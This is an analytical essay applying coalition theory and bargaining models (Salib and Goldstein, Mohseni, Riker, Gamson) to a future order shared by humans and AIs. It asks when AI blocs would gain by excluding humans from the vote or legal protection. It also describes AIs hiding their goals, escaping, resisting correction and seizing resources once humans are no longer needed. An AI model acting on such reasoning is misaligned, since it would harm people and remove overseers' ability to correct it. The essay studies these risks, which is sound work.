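# Would a coalition of AIs exclude humans? Coalition theory applied to a society of humans and AIs

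## The proposal for a shared order and the question it raises

Coalition theory is the study, in political science and economics, of how groups form to win, how they divide what they win, and when they drop members or split. Its usual cases are parties forming a government, generals around a dictator, and states allied in a war. Some writers on artificial intelligence have proposed what is in effect another case, a mixed order in which humans and advanced AI systems belong to a single legal and political system. Its members would differ greatly in strength, and it would last only as long as the strongest had reason to keep the others in.

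### Three proposals

An early version of this proposal comes from the economist Robin Hanson. In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009) he recalled asking his students what kind of robots they would want in the future. Most wanted weak, short-lived robots without values of their own. Experts at a workshop a few days earlier had accepted powerful robots but insisted that they have the right values. Hanson thought both groups missed the larger point. Someone who has to emigrate looks for a country where people want what she can sell, where goods are cheap, and where the law keeps others from robbing her, rather than one that scores well on a survey of values. Hanson would apply the same test to AIs. While they are not vastly more capable than humans, humans should want them to be productive and law-abiding. Once they are, humans will be like pensioners choosing where to retire. They will have few skills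 to sell and will depend on their neighbours to respect their property.

Hanson's condition is that the same body of law governs AIs' dealings with each other and with humans. In remarks from 2010 that he quotes in *Chalmers Reply #2*, he advised using the same or similar institutions to keep the peace within each group and between the two. AIs that relied on the law for their own safety would then be reluctant to suspend it for humans alone, partly for fear of the precedent. Hanson concluded in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* that AIs which grew powerful gradually under shared law would have no more reason to exterminate humans than people now have to exterminate retirees.

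In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) give the idea a legal programme and a formal argument. They consider AI systems that are at least as capable as humans, can carry out long plans, and have goals somewhat different from human goals. Under present law, the company that builds such a system owns it and may switch it off or retrain it. A system with its own goals therefore has reason to resist, and humans who foresee this have reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma with illustrative payoffs. If humans and AIs leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does (5,000 rather than 3,000, or 1,000 rather than nothing), so both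 attack and get 1,000 each instead of 3,000.

The remedy is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue in tort, that is, claim compensation for harm. An AI could then sell, say, the formula for a vaccine in return for computing time. Without property rights, anyone could take the computing time away, and without tort rights, a buyer could threaten to destroy the AI unless it lowered its price. Corporations, which are also not human, already hold all three rights. These rights matter because they permit trade, and a long run of trade can be worth more to both sides than one successful attack. Salib and Goldstein argue that a right against shutdown alone would not have the same effect, because it burdens humans and gives them nothing in return, so AIs would expect humans to withdraw it. A contract between the two sides not to destroy each other would not work either, because a party that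 broke it would leave no court in which to sue.

Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to copy themselves, to improve their own capabilities or to full privacy, and they warn that an AI population free to copy itself could soon outnumber humans many times over. They make no strong prediction about whether AIs should vote. They concede that the incentives would not work on an AI so powerful that it could defeat humans with almost no loss to itself, or had nothing left to gain from dealing with them.

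Matthew Barnett makes a similar proposal in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, with more attention to timing. He expects AI agents with their own goals to appear before any of them is strong enough to seize power. Because people could modify or delete these agents at will, the agents would have an incentive to hide their goals, escape, or ask for freedom. Barnett would grant much of what they asked for, including self-ownership and the ability to enter contracts, so that they could pursue their goals openly. He considers this compatible with technical controls on AIs. His main argument is that humans would benefit, and he keeps it separate from the case for AI welfare.

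A commenter on the essay objected that whatever the law allows AIs to do, they will still have a motive to break it. An AI that is allowed to own property can still gain by breaking another rule or by getting the rule changed. Barnett answered that people with conflicting aims mostly live in peace because the law makes cooperation the better choice. An AI that wanted only paperclips and was about as capable as a human would get more of them by openly buying and making them than by stealing, since a thief risks deactivation. This is a good answer for a lone AI facing police stronger than itself, but it doesn't address the other half of the objection, about AIs that could together change the rule.

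The general worry is that members strong enough to rule may also change who counts as a member. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack, so that a strong member who preys on a weak one faces a stronger group. This works as long as the members who hold most of the power stay committed to it. If AIs came to hold most of the power, they could keep defending one another and stop defending humans. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, draws a historical parallel with humans, who have property law but never extended it to the dodo, nor reliably to humans of other cultures. In 2009, Hanson granted that the natives of a democracy might have a similar fear, that a large number of newcomers would vote to overturn the law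 under which the natives prosper.

### Ruling, voting and protection

In Salib and Goldstein's game, humans are one player and AIs are the other. The worry about redrawing the line concerns a society of many members, some of whom can combine against the rest. Stating that worry properly requires a few more terms.

Imagine a small republic whose 100 voters settle everything by majority. Forty are humans, 35 are copies of an AI model called A, and 25 are copies of another called B. Twenty children and ten foreign residents, all human, live there without a vote. A **bloc** is a set of members that acts together in politics. Suppose the copies of A form one bloc, the copies of B a second and the human voters a third. The **selectorate** is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leadership, here the 100 voters. A **winning coalition** is a set of members strong enough, in votes or force, to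 impose its decisions on the rest. No single bloc has the necessary 51 votes, but any two together do. The **protected group** is everyone whose life, property and legal claims the order defends, whether or not they take part in ruling. Here it includes all 130 residents.

The words "or force" matter because the copies of B might get their way with only 25 votes if they ran the power grid and were willing to shut it down.

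Humans in this republic could lose a vote, the right to vote, or legal protection, and discussions of AI takeover often conflate these losses. If A and B pass a tax that falls mainly on humans, the humans have lost a vote, but they are still in the selectorate and may join with B next year to repeal the tax. If A and B restrict the franchise to AIs, the humans lose the right to vote. This is much harder to reverse, because they no longer have 40 votes to offer anyone. B may come to regret it too, since A's 35 votes are a majority of the remaining 60. Even then, the courts may still enforce human contracts and the police may still come when a human calls. Humans lose legal protection only when the order stops defending their lives, property and claims, which reduces the protected group from 130 to 60.

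A group can therefore lose the vote and still keep the law's protection. Children generally cannot vote, but the law still punishes people who rob or injure them. Salib and Goldstein point out that United States courts enforce the contracts of non-citizen immigrants and foreign corporations, though neither may vote in federal elections. Few governments tax either group so heavily that these rights become worthless, because that would destroy the benefit of granting them.

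It is unclear how much this should reassure humans. Children have parents in the selectorate. A foreigner often has a government that may protest or retaliate, and a foreign company can take its business elsewhere. Hanson's retirees are an even weaker parallel, because retirees vote. Each of these groups has someone powerful who cares what happens to it, and humans under a coalition of AIs might or might not have anyone like that.

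Salib and Goldstein's proposed rights would by themselves put AIs roughly where foreigners are now, inside the protected group but outside the selectorate. They could not vote to *narrow* the order, that is, to remove some members from the winning coalition, the selectorate or the protected group. They would have to use force, buy influence or win the vote first. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that AIs with property could buy both weapons and influence. A rule against AI voting would therefore delay only one of these routes to exclusion.

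### The law in late 2026

Nothing like a mixed order exists yet. Salib and Goldstein observe that companies own the AI systems they create. In the best-known exception, Saudi Arabia awarded citizenship to Sophia, a talking robot, but this was a gesture made as part of an investment event, which Cato Unbound describes.

Several American states have moved to rule out AI personhood in advance. Idaho enacted a law against it in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). When that article appeared on 29 June 2026, Oklahoma's House had passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2, and others were pending in Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri. In September, Kentucky legislator Adrielle Camuel was introducing another, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered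 a 'person'* (2026).

Some of the bills go well beyond personhood. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them legal personality. A clause quoted in *Ohio House Bill 469*, a commentary on LessWrong, adds that no AI system shall "be considered to possess consciousness". The bill went to a House committee in October 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* (2025). In Missouri, a committee voted 10 to 0 for a bill that defines "person" to exclude any AI system, according to a summary from the Missouri House of Representatives. One Missouri version, which reached committee in February according to BillTrack50 (2026), would also bar AIs from marrying or holding corporate leadership roles. The corporate restriction matters more for a mixed order, because an AI that directed a corporation would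 indirectly gain much of Salib and Goldstein's package.

Most of the sponsors do not seem to be thinking of AI rule. Oklahoma's sponsor, quoted in Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood*, said that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would", and he presented his bill as a way to stop companies from shifting blame for accidents onto their software. The Kentucky bill would similarly prevent the use of AI as a shield from criminal liability. Washington's bill began as a reaction to a city's vote to give a river legal rights, and it lists AI alongside weather and astronomical objects.

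None of the laws and bills that The Regulatory Review surveyed expires or provides for scientific review, but a later legislature can repeal them. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, has challenged Utah's law in court, and the case was pending in June. For now, human majorities decide who counts, and AIs have no vote. Critics of a mixed order fear that AI majorities would make that decision and humans would have no vote.

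### Political actors without a claim about consciousness

The analysis of coalitions doesn't depend on whether AI systems feel anything, and the Ohio bill may well be right that they don't. To count as a political actor, a system must favour some outcomes over others fairly consistently and choose its actions by their likely outcomes, taking into account what others will do. An interest, in this sense, is an outcome that the system's behaviour reliably promotes. Firms and states have interests of this kind, and we can predict that a firm will lobby against a tax without settling whether it has experiences. Salib and Goldstein treat AIs the same way. Their argument depends only on behaviour, which, unlike consciousness, can be observed.

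Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, defend the much stronger view that a system that felt nothing could in principle be a person with claims of its own on society. They start from the philosopher John Rawls, for whom a person in political matters is anyone with the capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good, roughly a view of what is worth pursuing in life. They argue that neither capacity requires sentience. They do not believe that present AI systems qualify, or that later ones will without deliberate design. They also resist simply giving such systems human rights, because artificial persons would differ from natural ones in basic respects, including what it takes for one to go on existing.

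Under coalition theory, an AI does not have to be a person to join a coalition. An AI with no sense of justice can join, and is perhaps the member to worry about most. But it does need to persist for some time. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that an instance of a language model that lasts a few minutes could be a person. Such an instance could hardly maintain an alliance either, unless other copies carried on with the same aims. This is one reason to treat the bloc, rather than a single running copy, as the political unit. Whether copies of a model act together is an empirical question.

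An interest in this sense need not be selfish. An AI whose behaviour steadily favoured keeping humans in the selectorate would also have an interest, and would vote accordingly. Exclusion becomes a real possibility when AIs have different aims from humans and would achieve more of them if humans were no longer in the selectorate.

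## What a coalition gains and loses by leaving humans out

Suppose the AIs in a mixed order could take everything humans own. They would gain land, energy, machines and money, but they would lose what humans contributed to production and suffer any damage humans did before losing. The lost output and the damage make up human **leverage**, which is what a party can withhold from others, or the damage it can do them, if bargaining fails. Exclusion benefits the AIs when the value of the resources exceeds that of the leverage.

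An example with invented numbers shows how AIs could come to gain from excluding humans without becoming more hostile. If AIs held all the resources and humans still worked for them, the AIs would produce 100 units of whatever they want. Humans hold a fifth of the resources, so the AIs produce 80. If the AIs seized that fifth and humans stopped working, the AIs would use the resources less well and produce 70, a loss of 10. Some years later, after robots have taken over more of the work, the AIs could produce 90 on their own. Seizure would then gain them 10, minus whatever humans destroyed in the process.

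### Mohseni's model

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models this balance as a bargaining problem and asks when humans would end up better off than they were before AI. This is a stricter test than survival, since humans could keep the law's protection and still be no better off.

Humans and the AI divide one unit of resources. Humans get a share x and the AI gets the rest, 1 − x. The human payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is the productivity of resources in human hands, so each equal increase in x helps humans less than the last. Before AI, humans had everything (x = 1) and s was 1, which gave them a payoff of about 0.63. AI raises s, so humans can reach 0.63 with a smaller share, which Mohseni calls x_h. Under his formula, x_h equals 1/s. If AI makes human resources ten times as productive, humans are as well off as before with a tenth of the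 world's resources.

The AI's output depends on its capability, κ, on its share of resources and on whether humans are still contributing. The AI is fully productive only if humans get at least a minimum share, x̄, which sustains their labour, institutions and infrastructure. Below x̄, its productivity drops to a fraction θ of the full level. Mohseni calls θ the AI's independence. At θ = 0 the AI can produce nothing without humans, and at θ = 1 it is just as productive without them. In the example above, θ rose from 0.7 to 0.9.

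An AI that doesn't care about humans at all keeps κ(1 − x) if it concedes a share x and humans cooperate, and κθ if it concedes nothing and goes without them. It prefers the deal as long as x is less than 1 − θ, so humans can get at most the fraction of output that depends on them. The AI's capability, κ, doesn't affect this limit because it multiplies both sides of the comparison. A vastly more capable AI would concede up to the same share, provided it still needed humans to the same degree.

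Humans can add to this if they can do damage. Let γ be the output the AI would lose in a conflict, as a fraction of what it could produce with all resources and full productivity. Going it alone then yields only κ(θ − γ), and the AI will accept any human share below 1 − θ + γ. Humans can come out ahead of their position before AI only if

x_h < 1 − θ + γ.

The derivation assumes that γ is no greater than θ, meaning that humans cannot destroy more than the AI would produce alone. The condition is necessary but may not be sufficient, because the minimum share x̄ must also fit under the same ceiling. When θ = 1, the minimum no longer matters and the test is whether x_h is less than γ. The condition shows only that an acceptable deal exists, not that bargaining would reach it.

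### When exchange stops protecting humans

With s = 10, x_h is 0.1. If humans can do no damage, exchange can keep them above their old standard only while independence is below 0.9. The table shows the most an uncaring AI would concede at various levels of independence, assuming the minimum share x̄ is too small to matter.

| Independence (θ) | Ceiling on the human share (1 − θ) | Human payoff at that share (0.63 before AI) |
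|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Humans fall below their old standard while they are still useful. At θ = 0.95 they account for a twentieth of the AI's potential output but need a tenth of the resources to maintain that standard. The AI wouldn't necessarily exclude them, because it would rather concede 4% and produce 96 than concede nothing and produce 95. Humans would keep a place in the order but be worse off than they were before AI.

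The cut-off depends on the other quantities. If humans could destroy 5% of the AI's potential output, exchange and deterrence together would protect them up to θ = 0.95. If AI made human resources only three times as productive, x_h would be a third, and without any threat of damage the cut-off would fall to about 0.67. The threat of damage tends to weaken with time. Because γ is a fraction of the AI's potential output, an attack that could destroy a fixed number of data centres gives half the γ once there are twice as many.

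Mohseni explicitly assumes that independence rises with capability. Robots that could build and maintain the whole supply chain for computing would push θ towards 1. If new tasks for humans kept appearing, as they have with past technologies, θ might never reach 1. The model cannot determine which will happen, but it does show that the quantity to watch is how much of the labour, chips and power that AIs use still requires people.

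### Who gets the value of human cooperation

Humans can get at most 1 − θ, and they may get much less. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if talks failed, which for humans could be less than they had before AI. Above that floor, the split depends on bargaining power, which in Mohseni's model includes advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit to a position. As the AI's bargaining power approaches its maximum, humans get the greater of what they would have if talks failed and what the minimum share x̄ gives them.

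Suppose again that s is 10, that x̄ is 0.05, and that humans would lose half of what they had before AI in a breakdown. Their payoff would be 0.32 from a breakdown and 0.39 from the minimum share, so they end up with 0.39, about three-fifths of their old standard, even if the AI can produce nothing without them. The AI gives them only enough to keep them working. In the example that Mohseni traces through time, where s is 3 and the AI's bargaining power rises along with its independence, exchange stops protecting humans at an independence of about 0.34, well before the 0.67 at which no acceptable deal remains.

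Humans who had lost the vote but kept their jobs and contracts might well be in this position. A coalition that still needed their work would have no reason to let them starve, but it could raise their taxes until they were barely better off working than not, and they could not vote the taxes down.

Competition between AIs would raise the human share, but not above the value of what humans contribute. Suppose that models A and B in the small republic bid against each other for human workers, and that humans can work for only one of them. Each will keep raising its offer until winning is worth no more than losing, which happens when humans receive 1 − θ, the full value of their contribution. If θ is 0.95, that is 5% of the resources, and adding bidders will not raise it to the 10% humans need. There may also be fewer bidders than there seem to be, since copies of one model may bargain as one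 party. The result applies to what humans produce but not to their votes, which a rival bloc might want even from people whose labour was worthless to it.

Humans can also undercut one another. Suppose AIs cannot run their data centres without human electricians, and any of ten countries could supply them. Each country would rather accept a little less than lose the contract, so the price falls until the supplier is no better off than it would be without a deal. Mohseni proves that this happens however badly the AI needs the input. Suppliers have leverage if they control something the AI cannot get from anyone else, so the ten countries could have it if they sold jointly and none sold separately.

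In one of his computed cases, 5% of the population controls the chips and supply chain on which the AI depends. Even if the AI doesn't care about humans at all, this group stays above its old standard until the AI's independence reaches 0.92. At an independence of only 0.5, the rest of the population already needs the AI to care about human welfare, with a weight of 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap comes from assuming that ordinary people have less bargaining power than the owners and more to lose from a conflict. Without those assumptions, they would need no such care at 0.5. The assumptions seem reasonable for people whom the AI could easily replace with other people, and they imply that only a small group of humans may have leverage over the AI.

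### Repeated trade and its limits

Salib and Goldstein are more hopeful because they count on repeated trade. In their game, a surprise attack earns the attacker 5,000, while each small exchange under an enforceable contract earns each side 3. An attack ends the trade. After 1,667 exchanges each side has earned 5,001, so a party that expects the trade to continue indefinitely does better by not attacking.

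They leave out discounting, the tendency to value a later gain less than an earlier one, and suggest that including it would generally only raise the number of exchanges required. This understates the problem, because if each exchange is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before, the total approaches a limit however long trade goes on. That limit exceeds 5,000 only if the loss of value is below 0.06% per exchange. An AI that trades once a day could therefore discount the future by almost 20% a year and still prefer trade, but one that trades once a year would have to discount it by less than 0.06% a year.

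A bigger difference from Mohseni is what happens after an attack. Salib and Goldstein's attacker collects 5,000 and earns nothing more, while Mohseni's AI keeps the resources and goes on producing with them. If an attacker could earn 3 per round from what it had taken, the total earned from trade would never match the total from attacking. The argument from repeated trade therefore works only if human cooperation is worth more to the AIs each round than the resources they leave to humans, which is the same comparison Mohseni makes between 1 − θ and x.

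Salib and Goldstein's main reason for thinking that cooperation could stay valuable is comparative advantage, the economic principle that it can be worthwhile to hire someone who is worse than you at a job. In their example, a tax lawyer bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant takes a full hour and charges $300. The lawyer should still hire the accountant, because half an hour of her own time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI that wanted to discover prime numbers might pay humans to maintain servers, even if it could do the job better than any human, so that it could keep using its computing power to find primes.

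This works only if the resource that limits the AI is one that humans don't need. If chips are scarce, the AI gains from using human labour, because humans can live without advanced chips. If energy is scarce, the AI could make better use of the energy that keeps humans alive, so it has an incentive to take the power supply and let them starve. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a more powerful AI might remove the energy shortage by developing fusion, but an AI that always wants more primes would presumably find uses for the additional energy too.

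Mohseni replies more generally that comparative advantage shows that humans add something, so θ is less than 1. But to keep their old standard of living, humans have to add more than the share of resources they need. An AI might hire humans whose work raised its output by 2%, even though those humans needed 10% of the resources to live as well as before. The humans would also have to offer something that other humans could not supply more cheaply.

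Salib and Goldstein's second reason for peace is that war destroys resources the two sides could otherwise divide. In their example, a war destroys 20% of all resources and either side is equally likely to win. Each side can then expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any settlement that gives them more than that. This protects humans less if the sides are unequal. If the AIs had a 95% chance of winning, they would expect 76% from war and humans would expect 4%. Both sides would then prefer a peaceful settlement to war even if it left humans with only 5%.

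Humans could try to keep war damaging to AIs. Salib and Goldstein mention a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs took over, which would hurt AIs far more than humans. In Mohseni's terms, this raises γ. It could protect humans even after their work had become worthless, as long as the threatened loss grew as fast as AI output. But AIs would then be tolerating humans because of the danger they posed, and would have a strong reason to look for a way to disarm the system.

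Salib and Goldstein think only an extraordinarily powerful AI would fall outside their argument. It would need either weapons that could defeat humans before the humans could destroy anything valuable, or no shortage of any resource that human labour could save. Mohseni's condition can fail for a much less powerful AI. An AI with θ = 0.95 still gains from human work and may still fear a war, but humans cannot get back to their old standard without a substantial threat of damage. The two accounts are compatible because Salib and Goldstein ask when AIs would attack, while Mohseni asks when peace would be good for humans.

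The evidence that Salib and Goldstein cite suggests that trade promotes peace. Indian cities with a long record of commerce between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases, the people involved had similar abilities. Mohseni gives the harsher precedent of American horses and mules, most of which disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work. Horses could not own property or make contracts, so the comparison doesn't refute Salib and Goldstein. But it suggests what may happen to those who depend on being useful for their support when they are no longer useful.

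AIs' dependence on humans might also protect humans without any bargaining. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) study AIs that reproduce under natural selection and need not plan. Copies of a model share the same weights and infrastructure, so one fault can disable many at once. If humans choose to restore the copies that have helped them, helping humans works as insurance against such faults, and models that give some help can outgrow models that give none. Helping humanity in general would not have this effect, because rival models would share the benefit without having helped.

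The protection works only if humans can accurately identify the helpful copies and AIs still need human repairs. AIs that learn to restore themselves lose the incentive to help. That incentive can also fade even if they don't learn to, because a growing number of AIs must share limited human repair work. Lo and Zhao find, however, that as long as AIs cannot restore themselves at all, AI numbers fall when the human population declines, and under their assumptions this stops AIs from driving humans to extinction. Dependence on humans is therefore important in both their model and Mohseni's, but neither provides evidence about how long it will last.

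### Whether humans would be cheap to satisfy

According to Mohseni, Matthew Barnett, who proposed giving AIs their freedom, argues that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. In a hugely productive economy, a tiny fraction of all resources would keep humans richer than they are today, and an AI with limited aims would gain almost nothing by taking that fraction too.

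Mohseni agrees that growth reduces the share of resources needed to satisfy humans. In his formula, if s is 1,000, humans need only a thousandth of the resources to match their old standard of living. But he argues that an AI that doesn't care about humans has no reason to give them even that much. Once θ is 1 and humans can do no damage, each unit left to them reduces what the AI can achieve, even if only slightly. The AI must care about humans at least a little to leave them that share, and how much it must care depends on what it would do with more resources.

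In the model, an AI gives weight α to human welfare and 1 − α to its own goal. For humans to be better off with a fully independent AI, α must be at least κx_h / (κx_h + 0.63). With x_h at 0.1, this minimum is about 0.61 when κ is 10, 0.94 when κ is 100 and 0.99 when κ is 1,000. The exact values mean little because they depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs, but the minimum approaches 1, or perfect alignment, as capability grows.

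This happens only if the AI's goals are insatiable, meaning that an extra unit of resources becomes ever more valuable to the AI relative to its value to humans. If human productivity grew as fast as AI capability (s = κ), an AI with all the bargaining power would need an α of about 0.73, however capable it became. Mohseni accepts that the assumption of insatiable goals could be false, but defends it by noting that humans need land, food and energy, that technology can reduce these needs only so far, and that an AI with an open-ended goal can use whatever resources it gets. For example, an AI that wanted to prove as many theorems as possible would keep finding uses for human farmland, while one that wanted to prove a single theorem might leave humans alone once it had the proof.

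It might not have to steal the farmland, either. AIs that outbid humans for land and energy could impoverish them legally and without violence. Mohseni grants that an AI would leave humans no worse off if it could get all it wanted without touching anything they had.

Barnett's argument also concerns humans who want only to consume. Many people also want to be able to correct an AI that is doing something they object to. Allowing this is a different kind of sacrifice for the AI, because correction interferes with its goal. An AI that values the goal will resist correction unless it cares enough about what humans want. More effective oversight threatens the goal more, so the AI must care more about humans to accept it. This holds even if the AI's goals are satiable. Voting is one means of correction in a mixed order, so a coalition might be willing to feed humans and still want them out of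 the selectorate.

### The bloc's gain and its members' gains

All these calculations treat the AIs as a single party, except for the bidding between AIs and one result in which Mohseni lets AI variants that keep more for themselves spread at the expense of the others. Salib and Goldstein defend using a single AI player by arguing that millions of copies with identical goals act as one decision-maker if they can coordinate. That may be right for the copies of model A, but it is harder to justify treating A and B together as one player.

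In the earlier case, seizing human resources raises AI output from 80 to 90. Suppose A had been producing 50 of the 80 and B the other 30, largely by working with humans. After the seizure, A might produce 68 and B 22. The AIs together would gain 10, but B would lose 8. B would then have reason to oppose the exclusion even if it didn't fear being excluded next, unless A could compensate it and B believed the payments would continue.

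Conversely, an exclusion that is bad for the group can go ahead because some member profits. Salib and Goldstein quote Pieter Emmer's account of the Inquisition in Portugal, which confiscated the property of wealthy merchants suspected of secretly practising Judaism and spent the proceeds on finding more of them. Anyone who had lent money to an imprisoned merchant could not recover it, and foreign traders became reluctant to deal with the Portuguese. The country lost much of its commercial class, and according to Emmer the king and the nobility could do little to stop it.

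## The smallest coalition that can win

If A gains from an exclusion and B loses by it, much depends on who would form a coalition with whom. The political scientist William Riker gave the best-known answer in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962). His **size principle**, quoted in *Preliminary Insights into the Formation of Minimal Winning Coalitions in Western Europe* (Improta, 2023), is that people form coalitions "just as large as they believe will ensure winning and no larger".

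Riker derived the principle for contests over a fixed prize, where one member's gain is another's loss. He assumed that members can make side payments, so they can split the prize in any proportions and use part of it to buy support. He also assumed that everyone is rational and fully informed about the others.

Suppose five equal blocs each pay 12 units of tax, and a majority decides who gets the resulting 60. If three blocs keep it all, each receives 20, a net gain of 8. If four share it, each gains 3, and if all five share it, nobody gains. Any three members of a coalition of four do better by dropping the fourth, whose vote they don't need. They stop at three because two blocs aren't a majority. The three need not dislike the blocs they leave out, and we can't tell from this argument which two will be left out.

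Hardin, in *Hollow Victory*, found that the proof holds only for a very restricted class of fixed-prize games. Shepsle (1974), in *On the Size of Winning Coalitions*, had reached a more favourable conclusion in reply to an earlier critic, but he relied on one particular theory of how such games end. It seems safest to treat the principle as describing a pressure on coalitions to shrink, which other pressures may outweigh.

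### Paying partners by weight

To predict which members a coalition would choose, we need to know how much of the prize each would take. William Gamson proposed a rule for this in 1961. As Breton, Ortuño-Ortin and Weber describe it, each member of the winning coalition receives a share proportional to what it contributed, so a bloc that supplies a tenth of the coalition's votes gets a tenth of the prize.

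In this example, a mixed order has four AI blocs. P has 34 votes, Q has 27, R has 21 and S has 12. Humans have the other 6 and vote together. Winning takes more than 50 votes. A **minimum winning coalition** is a winning coalition that would lose if any one member left. The table lists every such coalition and the shares its members would get under Gamson's rule.

| Coalition | Votes | Shares of the prize |
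|---|---|---|
| P, Q | 61 | P 56%, Q 44% |
| Q, R, S | 60 | Q 45%, R 35%, S 20% |
| P, R | 55 | P 62%, R 38% |
| Q, R, humans | 54 | Q 50%, R 39%, humans 11% |
| P, S, humans | 52 | P 65%, S 23%, humans 12% |

The winning coalition with the fewest votes is P, S and humans. Each member gets a larger share there than in any other winning coalition, because a bloc's share is its own votes divided by the coalition's total. P could win with R alone, but R would take 38% of the prize, while S and the humans together take 35%. The humans are included because they add just enough votes for P and S to win and take only a small share.

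P gains less than four percentage points by choosing two light partners over R, so a little added difficulty in negotiating with a third party would cancel the advantage. Improta notes that some theorists, following Michael Leiserson, apply the size principle to the number of parties rather than the number of votes. Under that version, P would join with Q or R, and humans would be excluded.

Now suppose that P gains five votes at the humans' expense, so that P has 39 and humans have 1. P and S then have 51 votes and can win without anyone else. No losing coalition could now win by adding the humans. This change happens when humans go from 2 votes to 1. If humans had 2 votes and P had 38, P and S would have only 50 and would need the humans to win, although Gamson's rule would give humans only 4% of the prize.

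Having many votes doesn't protect humans from exclusion either. In the small republic described earlier, where humans have 40 votes, A has 35 and B has 25, the winning pair with the fewest votes is A and B, with 60. A would get 58% of the prize with B but 47% with the humans, and B would get 42% with A but 38% with the humans. The humans are left out because, as the largest bloc, they would take the largest share of the prize. If AI numbers then grew, humans might become attractive partners because they would take a smaller share, and later have too few votes to help any coalition win.

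These predictions depend on Gamson's rule, and the evidence for it is mixed. *In coalitions, parties tend to receive their proportional share of ministries* (Bucur 2016) finds that both large and small parties in European coalition governments tend to get their proportional share, after accounting for the importance of each post. *Bargaining in legislatures over government formation* calls the rule's record "remarkably robust" and contrasts it with standard bargaining theory, which predicts that a party's share depends on what its support makes possible, however many votes it has.

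In the first example, S has twice as many votes as the humans but is no more useful to a coalition. Q and R can reach a majority by adding either one, and P needs both to win without Q or R. The same coalitions would win if P had 3 votes, Q and R had 2 each, S and the humans had 1 each, and winning took 5. If the blocs in the winning coalition split the prize in proportion to those numbers, humans would get 20% whenever they were included. But P would get 60% in any of its minimum winning coalitions, so it would have no reason to prefer humans to R.

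According to *Commitment timing in coalitional bargaining*, earlier laboratory studies mostly found that players are paid according to this kind of usefulness, with a slight bias towards shares proportional to votes. The bias may be partly due to inexperience. *The Determinants of Multilateral Bargaining* (Baranski and Morton, 2020) pooled data from comparable experiments and found that players with more votes claimed more for themselves even when the extra votes gave them no extra power. It estimates that this illusion would take about 21 games to wear off when players make proposals. AIs that calculated carefully might never have it. In that case, a small vote would be worth more to humans but would no longer make them the partner who would accept the smallest share.

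### Why no division lasts

Whatever rule the winners use, the losers can try to break them up. Suppose two AI blocs and one human bloc, each with the same number of votes, divide 100 units by majority vote. The AI blocs agree to take 50 each. Humans, who would get nothing, offer the second AI bloc 60 and keep 40. The first AI bloc, now left with nothing, offers humans 50, which is more than the 40 they would have kept. Some bloc can always make another offer that breaks up the current deal.

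The bidding would continue however the prize was divided. If a bloc gets a share and the other blocs have a majority without it, they can vote to take that share and divide it among themselves, which leaves all of them better off. Only a bloc that every winning coalition needs is safe from this. None of P, Q, R, S and the humans is such a bloc, since even without P the others have 66 votes.

The instability helps whoever is currently losing. If P, S and humans form the lightest coalition, Q and R have 48 votes between them. They could offer humans 20% of the prize instead of 12% and still have 80% to divide. Humans could make similar offers to members of a coalition that excluded them, provided that those members could break their agreement and that humans had enough votes to matter. With only 1 vote to P's 39, humans would have nothing to offer.

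Taking away the humans' vote ends this competition for good. Suppose there are three equal blocs, and each pair is equally likely to form in any year and splits the prize evenly. A bloc then wins two years in three and averages 33 units a year. If the two AI blocs disenfranchise the humans, each gets 50 every year. They gain nothing in the first year, because as the winning pair they already took the whole prize, but they gain in later years because neither can be left out again.

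Voting between the two remaining blocs would also be stable, because each has exactly half the votes and neither can outvote the other. This depends on the two blocs having equal votes, which A and B in the small republic do not have.

### Cabinets and laboratory games

Political scientists have tested Riker's prediction mainly on governments in parliamentary systems, where parties bargain over ministries. Improta counts 698 cabinets in 20 West European countries between 1945 and 2021. Minimum winning coalitions made up 28.5% of them, and oversized coalitions, which included at least one party they didn't need for a majority, made up 31%. Most of the rest were single-party majorities or minority governments.

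In *Executive-Legislative Relations*, Lijphart (2012) finds much the same in 30 parliamentary democracies from 1945 to 2010. Of 351 cabinets, 106 were oversized coalitions and 85 were minimum winning coalitions. In both sets of data, slightly more than half the coalitions with a majority included parties they didn't need for it, whereas hardly any would have if the size principle were a law of cabinet formation.

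The principle is better supported by data on how long cabinets last. In Lijphart's data, minimum winning coalitions lasted 3.64 years on average and oversized ones 2.27. He counts a cabinet as ended when its party composition changes, so some of the oversized coalitions may have ended by dropping a surplus partner, as Riker would expect. The averages don't show how many did. Austria fits Riker's principle poorly, because it had oversized coalitions continuously from 1947 to 1966.

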